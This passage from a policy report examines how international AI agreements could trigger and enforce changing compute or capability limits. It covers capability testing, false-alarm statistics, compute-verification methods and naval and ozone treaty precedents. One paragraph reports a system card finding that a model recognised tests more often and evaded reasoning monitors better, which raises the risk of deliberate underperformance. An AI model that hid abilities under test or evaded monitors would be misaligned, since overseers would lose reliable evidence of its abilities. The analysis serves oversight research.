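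METR's measure would work better in a conditional clause than in an automatic one. If the central estimate rose above, say, 1.5, the clause could require the company to give a regulator the unredacted evidence and the regulator to decide whether to tighten the limit. An automatic cut at exactly 2 would depend too much on which of several defensible calculations the parties used. It could also come late, because evaluators need scores from several models before they can see that the trend has changed.

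### Why a test can miss an ability

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so the error usually delays the trigger. A high score proves that the model can do the task, provided that it didn't cheat or see the answers in advance, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability. Drafters can allow for this by setting the trigger score below the level they consider dangerous. Embedded evaluators could help them choose the margin by comparing their own test results with what the company's staff achieve with the same model in ordinary work.

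A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes tests of its conduct less informative. If it also had a reason to hide an ability, it might underperform. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being tested. The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). These findings do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately underperformed, but they weaken the case for relying on a model's written reasoning to rule that out.

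Evaluators can make a test look more like ordinary work, and they can study records of real use. A capable model may still notice small differences between a test and real use, and behave differently when tested. A party relying on the trigger would want evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as how much work the company gets from it.

Companies can also influence the result by choosing what to show. The METR study had unusually good access, yet Anthropic withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. The choice of model matters as much. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 partly because it could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Tests just before a release, such as METR's evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in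 September, would not reveal a stronger model that the company kept for its own use.

An agreement could reduce the company's influence over the test by letting the evaluators pick any model from the company's full list, at any time, and by keeping the tasks secret until the test. The company might still leave a model off the list, but that would be a clear violation of the agreement rather than a favourable choice of which model to test.

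### False alarms in repeated tests

Even a good test will sometimes give the wrong answer, and regular testing adds up the chances. Take a test that the parties run every quarter for five years, or 20 times. Suppose that the model stays below the threshold throughout, and that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

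or 64%. The parties would probably tighten the limit at least once for no reason.

They could instead require two alarms in a row. The chance that two given consecutive tests both give false alarms is 0.05², or 0.25%. Twenty tests contain 19 such pairs, so the chance of at least one double false alarm is at most 19 × 0.25%, or about 5%. The exact figure is 4.4%, because pairs can overlap.

Requiring two alarms in a row makes real crossings harder to catch. Suppose a model crosses the threshold just before a test, and each test has a 90% chance of detecting it (the test's sensitivity). If one alarm is enough, the chance of catching the crossing within two tests is 1 − 0.1², or 99%. If two in a row are required, the chance is 0.9², or 81%. It rises to 97% within four tests, but by then the model could have been over the threshold for more than nine months.

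All of these figures assume that errors in one test are independent of errors in the next. In practice, an error would probably make the same error more likely at the next test. The model would score too high each time if the test tasks had leaked into its training data, and too low each time if the evaluators used the same weak instructions every quarter. The table shows what happens if an error has a 50% chance of recurring at the next test, while the average error rates stay the same.

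| Outcome | One alarm, independent errors | Two in a row, independent errors | One alarm, recurring errors | Two in a row, recurring errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false trigger in 20 tests | 64% | 4.4% | 43% | 23% |
| Real crossing caught within two tests | 99% | 81% | 95% | 85% |

When errors recur, the two-alarm rule produces about five times as many false triggers as the simple calculation gives. A single alarm also becomes less likely to catch a real crossing. If every error recurred, the second test would add nothing.

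It would be better for a second team to run a confirmation test with different tasks soon after the first alarm, instead of three months later. If the two teams' errors were independent, the chance of a false trigger over 20 quarters would still be about 5%, and the chance of catching a real crossing would be 81% in the first quarter and 96% by the second. But the teams could make the same error if both relied on the same company for access, or if the model recognised both tests.

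Nobody has established that a test for a dangerous ability has a 5% false-alarm rate or 90% sensitivity. The parties could get rough estimates of both rates by having several teams test older models that researchers understand well. Those estimates might not hold for a new model, particularly one that was better at recognising tests. The parties would also have to decide in advance who rules on a contested result.

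### Testing between rival states

Employee-like access would be very difficult to arrange between rivals. AI companies already worry about letting evaluators from their own country see their secrets. American and Chinese companies are unlikely to give evaluators from the other country laptops and desks beside their researchers, and their governments would probably forbid it. Amodei's September plan leaves cooperation with authoritarian governments until its last step, and he acknowledges how hard it would be to verify compliance.

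The two states could agree on a narrower procedure. A joint team could bring sealed tasks to a guarded site in the developer's country, run them on a copy of the model and leave with only the scores. This would protect the model's weights and training methods. But the team would depend on the host to choose the model and do much of the elicitation, the steps where a company can most easily influence the result. Reporting only a pass or a fail would leak less information but would not show how close the result was to the threshold.

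The host country's own evaluators could do more thorough work, but a rival country would have to trust them. The rival would find redactions harder to accept, too. Americans who doubt METR's conclusions can ask Congress to demand the missing evidence from Anthropic, but the Chinese government has no power to demand it. A rival would also have to consider that the host's government might help the company hide a model.

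A foreign government can always test a company's released models, but these may be well behind its internal ones. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The faster trend became clear only with the unreleased models. A rival could reasonably conclude that the trigger had been met if a public model passed the threshold, but would learn very little about the company's internal models if none did.

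## Checking compute triggers and compliance with a changed limit

Rivals can check compute more easily than capability, because large training runs need chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. Under a clause based on compute, they must still confirm that a training run reached the trigger and, once the limit has changed, that every party obeys the new one. The trigger usually concerns a single run, while the new limit applies to every AI chip a party has, including any it did not declare.

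### Confirming that a run reached the trigger

Scher and colleagues would require a country to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The report would cover the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model.

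Inspectors could compare the estimate with the hardware's capacity. For example, 1,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²³ operations in ten days. If a developer declared a run of 10²³ FLOP but kept all those chips busy for ten days, it would have to explain what else it used them for.

The clause must also define an operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes the operations that a training method requires from those that the chip carries out. The number format also matters, because an Nvidia A100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit floating-point numbers, and integer operations are not, strictly speaking, FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, which for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, avoided this problem by counting both integer and floating-point operations.

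These checks work for a run that the developer declares. If the developer hides it, confirming the trigger means finding the run, which is as hard as enforcing the new limit. Still, an engineer's records of one large run could be enough to prove that the trigger was met, whereas no single piece of evidence can prove that a country has no hidden runs.

### Three ways to break the new limit

A party could break the new limit with chips inspectors already monitor, with new chips that never enter monitoring, or with existing chips it hid from the start. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten treat these as three sub-problems and ask how low a limit can go before the solution to each stops working. They call that level the enforcement breaking point.

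They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, because a small data centre looks like any other building. Yet the eight proposals they compare focus mostly on chips already under monitoring. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility, so legal or political obstacles could stop enforcement sooner.

### Monitoring declared chips

Under the Scher draft, each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and list the chips in a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

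At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. They could check the register against the serial numbers on the racks, and tamper-proof cameras would show whether anyone moved or altered the hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. But inspectors can't tell what servers are computing by looking at them.

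**Power measurement.** A meter on the electricity supply gives some evidence of that. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (idling and running a finished language model) and used it to flag anything different. The monitor detected all 188 test episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

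This result is promising, but Kimpson used only one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. Even with the detector's low rate of false alarms, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour from a site of 10,000 chips if each chip had its own monitor. They would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

The method also depends on a complete and uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which alert inspectors to the problem. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely and sometimes test the monitor with work they know is training. Kimpson finds, however, that such a test doesn't expose every corrupted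 recording.

An adjusted cap raises a further difficulty, because it usually permits some training. Inspectors then need to know how much computation took place as well as what kind. The power a chip draws at time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) × *F*(*t*) + *P*₀(*t*)

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation uses, and *P*₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling. The meter gives only *P*. Since *r* and *P*₀ can both vary, the same reading is consistent with different amounts of computation.

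Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100 chips to estimate the uncertainty. In the worst case, a verifier with only power readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. The figure fell to 0.059 when the operator was under the tightest restrictions and the verifier could repeat the declared work under observed conditions.

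If the same 5.9% of capacity were unexplained at a site with 10,000 H100s, that capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days and reach a cap lowered to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in about 17 hours. Power readings can therefore support a falling cap only in combination with other evidence.

**Network measurement.** With 2025 methods, chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running one. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow connections between chips could therefore prevent large-scale training while still allowing ordinary use. This would become less reliable if developers learned to train well over slow connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could check it later, but the design is still schematic.

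**Rerunning declared work.** The operator declares each job and saves intermediate results. The verifier then repeats parts of the job on trusted chips and compares the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers of commercial AI services. This version divides the computation into blocks and records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the data at each block's boundaries. The customer recomputes selected blocks. The hashes must match exactly, but the recomputed numbers need only agree within a small tolerance because different hardware can give slightly different results.

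The verifier can check a random sample of blocks instead of repeating the whole job. If 1% of the blocks were false, checking 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false block (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A successful rerun shows that the declared work is genuine, but the site may have done other work too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose combining reruns with power readings to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computation expected at the site. They say engineers still have to develop several things, including secure meters, good estimates of the power each job should use, and tests for data or code designed to deceive a partial rerun.

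**Verified switch-off.** If these methods do not give enough assurance, the Scher draft requires the site to power off its chips and requires inspectors or approved devices to keep checking that they stay off. This largely avoids having to interpret power readings, because a chip without power can't compute. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, since the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to all its chips from a single point.

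Switching chips off would suit an adjustment clause that limits a party's total capacity. If a trigger halved that capacity, inspectors could count the chips that remained on, without examining what each one did. A lower cap on a single training run is harder to enforce this way, because the remaining chips could still exceed it by running for longer. Switching chips off also stops useful work that the agreement permits, but unlike destroying them, it is easy to reverse if the limit later rises.

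### What rivals can check without seeing secrets

A verifier who reruns a company's work could learn its training methods, and some sites also handle military or intelligence data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to check such work without revealing it:

1. Hardware at the developer's site produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the content of the code and data without disclosing them.
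2. The developer sends the encrypted code and data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together. Neither side can read the other's information there.
3. Computers in the neutral data centre confirm that the material matches the commitment, run the verifier's tests on it and release only the results.

The test could give just a yes or no answer on whether a run stayed under the cap. If an adjustment clause changed the cap, the parties would only need to change a number in the test.

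The commitments could come from new devices attached to the network or from confidential computing, a security feature of some current AI chips that protects data during a computation and can certify which program ran. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing might allow a rapid start because the feature already exists. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says current versions are better suited to checking a single chip than a full frontier training run.

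Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this purpose. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind, and warn that manufacturers typically can't repair hardware flaws after production. Separate devices look like the better choice for rivals, because both sides could inspect them or make them together using older, simpler technology. Harack and colleagues think such devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. The neutral data centre would still need a design that both governments trusted with their secrets.

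Harack and colleagues judge that rival states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now. Much of this disagreement is about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover very sensitive work without exposing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. States that admitted inspectors could therefore start much sooner, while those that refused would have to wait for that technology or switch off the chips in question.

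### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that production stop at any factory where this is impossible.

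This should keep working at fairly low limits because inspectors follow each chip individually. If the limit fell far enough, much simpler chips from a small hidden factory might be enough to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become the main problem before that happens. A more immediate difficulty is that the United States would need access to the separate supply chain that Scher and colleagues acknowledge China is developing.

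An adjustable limit could also apply to chip production, since the Scher draft lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. Lowering the cap would slow the growth of capacity but would do little about chips already in use, which typically last a few years.

### Chips that enforce an updatable rule

The chips could also enforce the limit themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which could certify what the AI chip had done or block computations that broke a set of rules. Owners would have to install new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, or the guarantee processor would stop the AI chip from working.

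Such an update could put an adjustment into effect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks training above a compute threshold unless the model passes certain safety checks. To lower the threshold, the parties would write the new figure into an update and sign it with their digital keys. Owners would then have to install it before the old version expired.

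In the basic version of this scheme, every member of a small group of approvers must sign a change, so any of them could veto it. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and manufacturers would build the approvers' keys into each guarantee processor. A larger group would protect better against abuse, but it would be slower to agree, and the member least worried about AI would in effect decide how strict the rules were. A supermajority vote would remove the vetoes, but a major state might then fear that the others would use the rules against it.

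The approvers also need a rule for what happens if they disagree. If the old version expired, chips everywhere would lock, and one approver could use that threat to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old version. That would make the system more stable, but it would help those who oppose a lower cap, because they could refuse to sign the new figure and still hope for an extension. Chips would also have to prove which version they were running, so no state could secretly keep some of them on the old one.

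A simple automatic clause might not need new signatures. The approvers could sign a schedule of falling caps at the start, and the guarantee processor could apply each new cap on the right date, using the clock that tracks when updates expire. A trigger that depended on a capability test or an incident would still require someone to send the chips a signed message. Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet that only lets the rules become more permissive. This could work for relaxation conditions but would prevent any tightening.

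If firmware is updated every three months, an owner could delay an urgent cut to the limit for almost three months. A 30-day emergency cut under the Scher draft might therefore lapse before it reached some chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware versions might last only a month, but even that would barely be fast enough.

None of this hardware is ready for use between rivals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand covert attacks by a state, and hope that retrofitting existing chips might take one or two years. Manufacturers would also have to persuade each side that the other had not tampered with the devices. Among other safeguards, Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of the sample including at least one would be 1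 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 compromised devices, it would be about 10%.

The guarantees would not cover chips without the special hardware, which at first would be almost all chips. Countries would have to agree on which new chips need guarantee processors and how large a cluster of other chips anyone may run. A firmware update can't enforce either threshold, because the technology can't stop a country with its own factories from making unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect countries to renegotiate these thresholds continually as they learn how well oversight works and how dangerous the models trained on such clusters can be. Limits on chips outside the scheme would still depend on negotiation, even if chips inside it adjusted automatically.

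### Finding hidden chips

Public sources show who owns most AI chips, but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so a government should be able to find many more.

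Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even if inspectors found 98.5% of chips, as AI Futures Project expects, about 300,000 of today's total would stay hidden.

Satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

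A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Joshua Clymer's automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, although it could belong to a factory, while a load of 0.1 megawatts is common among ordinary businesses.

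These figures are for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from one study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

People may be the best source of information about smaller sites. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, partly because these need little new technology. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were to whoever was responsible. Small sites need fewer staff, so investigators would have fewer potential informants.

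### When a falling cap becomes unenforceable

An adjustment clause that lowers the cap can push it below the enforcement breaking point. Suppose inspectors reliably find any cluster of at least *N* chips, but a smaller one could run for a time *T* without discovery. If each chip performs *s* operations per second, the lowest cap that this search can protect is approximately

*C* = *N* × *s* × *T*

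For satellites, *N* is about 10,000. With *s* at 10¹⁵ operations per second and *T* at one year, *C* is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how large a hidden cluster must be to reach different caps within a year.

| Cap on one training run (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Prospects of finding the site, without deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 | Good: satellites are reliable at this size |
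| 10²⁶ | 3,200 | Uncertain: below the reliable range of satellites |
| 10²⁵ | 320 | Poor from outside: the building looks ordinary |
| 10²⁴ | 32 | Very poor from outside: the hardware fits in a small room |
| 3.7 × 10²² | 1 | Practically none |

The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP, therefore begin above the breaking point for satellites. If an adjustment clause divided the cap by three each year, the cap would fall below that point after just over a year. The proposal by Scher and colleagues begins far below it, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and relies on sales records, inspections and informants from the start. They hope to register all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the remaining covered clusters within two years, but they never expect to register every chip.

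That timetable depends heavily on domestic authorities, which can demand company records and search buildings. Scher and colleagues recognise that a rival would need assurance that those authorities were not themselves helping to hide chips. The methods that work best for small clusters therefore require the most trust in the other government. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 H100s used for one month could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so runs too small for their methods could violate a cap at that level.

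Aarne and Petrie are less worried about small clusters. They argue that actors with more compute will stay ahead as training methods improve, and can use their better models to defend against whatever others build. This is plausible if the agreement lets the leading models keep improving, but less convincing for a clause that holds ability constant, because the parties that obeyed the cap would not have better models to defend themselves with.

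A cap below the breaking point may still do some good. Many companies would obey it, and cheating would be slower and riskier than open development. But other parties would have less reason to believe everyone was complying, which could make them less willing to comply themselves.

Drafters could reduce the problem by registering small clusters from the start, before any adjustment makes them dangerous. Aarne and Petrie favour a low registration threshold, because a register costs little and makes it easier to extend oversight later. If inspectors also track all new chips, the hidden stock can't grow, and Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors would then need to search only when countries join. If a clause registered only large clusters at first, inspectors would have to repeat the search each time the cap fell, after owners had had years to disperse their chips.

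The clause could also make each cut to the cap depend on evidence that inspectors can enforce it. The parties might set up practice sites of different sizes and see how many the inspectors found. If the inspectors missed too many, the cap would stay the same, and the parties would turn to other measures, such as lowering chip production or switching off more of the declared chips.

| Task | What inspectors could verify now, with access | What needs development | What fails at low limits |
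|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a declared run reached the trigger | The code, the number of chips and the running time | Reruns that protect secrets | The number of runs may exceed what inspectors can examine |
| Confirm that monitored chips obey the new limit | That chips are present, and that chips declared off stay off | Reliable power and network monitoring, a neutral data centre, and chips that enforce updates | A small unexplained share of a large site is enough to exceed the cap |
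| Bring new chips into monitoring | Production at the few known advanced factories | A shared tracking system that also covers China's supply chain | Simpler chips from hidden factories may become sufficient |
| Find hidden chips | Most sites above 10 megawatts, if nobody conceals them | Better combinations of satellite, electricity, sales and human evidence | Satellites and electricity records can't distinguish small sites from ordinary buildings |

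## Deciding that a trigger has been met: procedures and precedents

Inspectors and evaluators can supply evidence, but a limit changes only when the evidence is found to meet the trigger. An agreement can base that decision on a published number or leave it to a technical body, a vote or a court. None of the eight older agreements that Finke surveyed has criteria for ending the agreement entirely, but governments have long had rules for changing limits already in force, and there are records of how several of those rules worked.

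### Four ways to decide

A trigger can depend on a published number, as in the formula for a falling compute cap. Once the new estimate of training efficiency is published, anyone can calculate the cap, and nobody has to make a decision. A party that dislikes the result can't vote against it, but it can withhold data, challenge the method or put pressure on whoever publishes the estimate.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and Amodei's plan both let a technical body decide whether a trigger has been met. The treaty gives this role to safety institutes, and the plan gives it to a qualified agency. Diario TI reports that under Amodei's plan, companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators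 could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

Such a body can act within days if it already has the evidence. Opponents can slow it down by refusing access or leaving its posts empty, and a government that controls it can use it against a company or country it dislikes. There is some precedent for delegating smaller decisions. Scholefield and colleagues note that Executive Order 14110 let the US commerce secretary revise its compute threshold, and that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have given the same task to a state agency.

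When states vote on a change, the number of votes required determines whether the greater danger is blocking a justified change or passing an unjustified one. Suppose seven states vote independently, and each has a 90% chance of supporting a justified change and a 5% chance of supporting an unjustified one. If all seven must agree, a justified change passes only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If five must agree, a justified change passes 97% of the time and an unjustified one almost never does. If any one state can make the change alone, a justified change is nearly certain to pass, but an unjustified one has a 30% chance of passing (1 − 0.95⁷). Real states often vote in blocs, which makes a majority rule less reliable than these figures suggest.

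On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The Frontier Act has a similar standard but lets the commerce secretary apply it, so the same evidence might stop a model much sooner.

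A court has advantages when the company holds the evidence. It can order the company to produce documents, hear experts from both sides and keep trade secrets sealed. A judge could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study. A court is also harder for a government to misuse than an agency the government controls.

The word "imminent" is the main problem. A trigger based on research automation is meant to give warning months before the worst danger, when a company could truthfully argue that no catastrophe was imminent. The government would also carry the burden of proof, and the company could appeal. A temporary order could stop the model while the case continued, but a judge would want good evidence before granting one.

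Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Amodei's outline, published six weeks later, would give regulators more power. It would also let states set stricter rules than the federal government, whereas the draft bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the bill's wording on this was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, argued that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever Amodei's essays propose.

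A court would be much less useful between rival states. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so each would have to agree to let the court hear a dispute about its own AI.

| Procedure | AI proposal that uses it | Speed | How a party could block it | How a party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published number | A formula for the compute cap | Immediate once the figure appears | Withhold data or get the rule changed | Manipulate the number |
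| Technical body's finding | Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Amodei's outline | Days to months | Refuse access or leave posts unfilled | Use the body against a rival |
| Vote | Changes to the thresholds in the Scher draft | Weeks to more than a year | Use a veto or gather a blocking minority | Outvote a minority for political reasons |
| Court | The Anthropic bill | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a full case | Appeal, or exploit the burden of proof | Bring weak cases to cause delay |

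The Scher draft combines two of these procedures: a technical body's finding to pause a training run, and a vote to change the thresholds.

### Battleships and their guns, 1936 to 1938

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, usually called the Second London Naval Treaty, contains both an automatic clause and a conditional one. The United States, France, Britain and several British Commonwealth countries signed it on 25 March 1936. Japan had refused to join.

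The automatic clause, in Article 4, limited guns on new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty, including Japan, had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

Japan declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, 1937). The limit then rose as the clause provided. Japan's reply settled whether the trigger had been met, so nobody had to inspect a ship or interpret evidence. Later that year, the US State Department asked in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, whether the other naval powers would keep to 14 inches anyway, but this attempt to save the lower limit failed.

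The clause worked, but Britain could not take full advantage of it. The historian Matthew Wright explains on Navy General Board, a naval history site, that the Admiralty expected Japan to refuse and wanted 16-inch guns for the ships of its 1937 programme. But it had to order the guns by late 1936, and Japan would not reveal its answer early. Britain therefore built three more ships with 14-inch guns, while the United States, working to a different schedule, switched to 16-inch ones. An AI developer that orders chips and plans training runs many months ahead could likewise have to commit before the trigger date, without knowing which limit will apply.

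The limit on battleship size was harder to adjust, because the adjustment depended on what Japan was secretly building. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Under Article 25, a party could exceed this if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits and the party thought its own national security required a departure. It first had to notify the other parties of what it intended and why. The parties would then consult for three months and try to keep the departure small, but the others could not forbid it.

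By early 1938 Eden was citing "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building larger ships or planning to (Hansard, 1938). On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were wrong. Japan refused on 12 February, arguing that exchanging information alone would not make disarmament fairer while the number of ships was unlimited (reply quoted in a chronology on ibiblio).

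The three governments still lacked proof. Johnson, an American diplomat in London, passed on a French statement that France could not establish with certainty what Japan was building (*The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). On 8 March, Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship beyond the limits (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*). He would have preferred to use Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, but read literally, that article let a party change only its building programme for the year, not the size limit.

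Hull then accepted Article 25. Because proof was missing, he proposed a note saying that Japan's refusal to provide information left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. According to The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938), Britain and the United States formally invoked the clause on 1 April and cited the absence of Japanese assurances.

A month in the treaty meant 30 days, so the three months ended on 30 June. On that day Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and took effect immediately. Wright points out that some authoritative histories wrongly describe this increase as automatic. The United States had originally wanted no upper limit, while the Admiralty wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons, partly because British dockyards could not handle much larger ships. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, told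 Parliament that 45,000 tons was the lowest figure on which the parties could agree (Hansard, 1938). Britain did not intend to go above 40,000 tons for the time being.

The parties' suspicion that the trigger had occurred was correct, but they badly underestimated the size of the ships. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and it displaced well over 60,000 tons. British and American officials had estimated at least 43,000. In 1936, naval attachés had thought that Japan might build ships of up to 50,000 tons, according to a telegram published by the US State Department. A party that infers a hidden AI project from another country's refusal to admit inspectors could also underestimate the project's size.

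### Binding votes on the ozone layer

The most successful precedent for a conditional clause is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten those limits by a vote that binds all of them.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the trigger is a scientific review. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, technology and economics, and the members then decide whether to change the limits. Any proposal must reach them at least six months before the meeting. The treaty text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry, requires members to make every effort to reach consensus and allows a two-thirds vote only as a last resort. The new limits bind every member and normally take effect six months after the official notice, according to the provision quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. They apply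 without ratification, even to members that voted against them.

The two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which protected the largest users. The 1990 London amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of the developing countries and of the other members. In practice, members have agreed on adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote gives a reluctant country less reason to hold out.

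The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also contained an automatic step. Consumption of the main chemicals had to fall to half its 1986 level unless the members voted to stop the cut, which required a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of total consumption. Those who wanted to keep the looser limit therefore had to organise a majority.

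On 29 June 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the change took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In November 1992 they brought the phase-out in developed countries forward to 1996. The 1992 adjustments bound all members, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

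Some adjustments changed a single number. Each country's cap on HCFCs, which industry used as substitutes for the older CFCs, was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. In 1995 the members cut the percentage from 3.1 to 2.8, as recorded in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. An AI agreement could likewise lower a compute cap by changing one number.

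The procedure worked as written, and the United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and should recover by around mid-century. This success owed much to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, which made each new limit easier to accept. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, so a country would usually give up more by accepting a lower cap.

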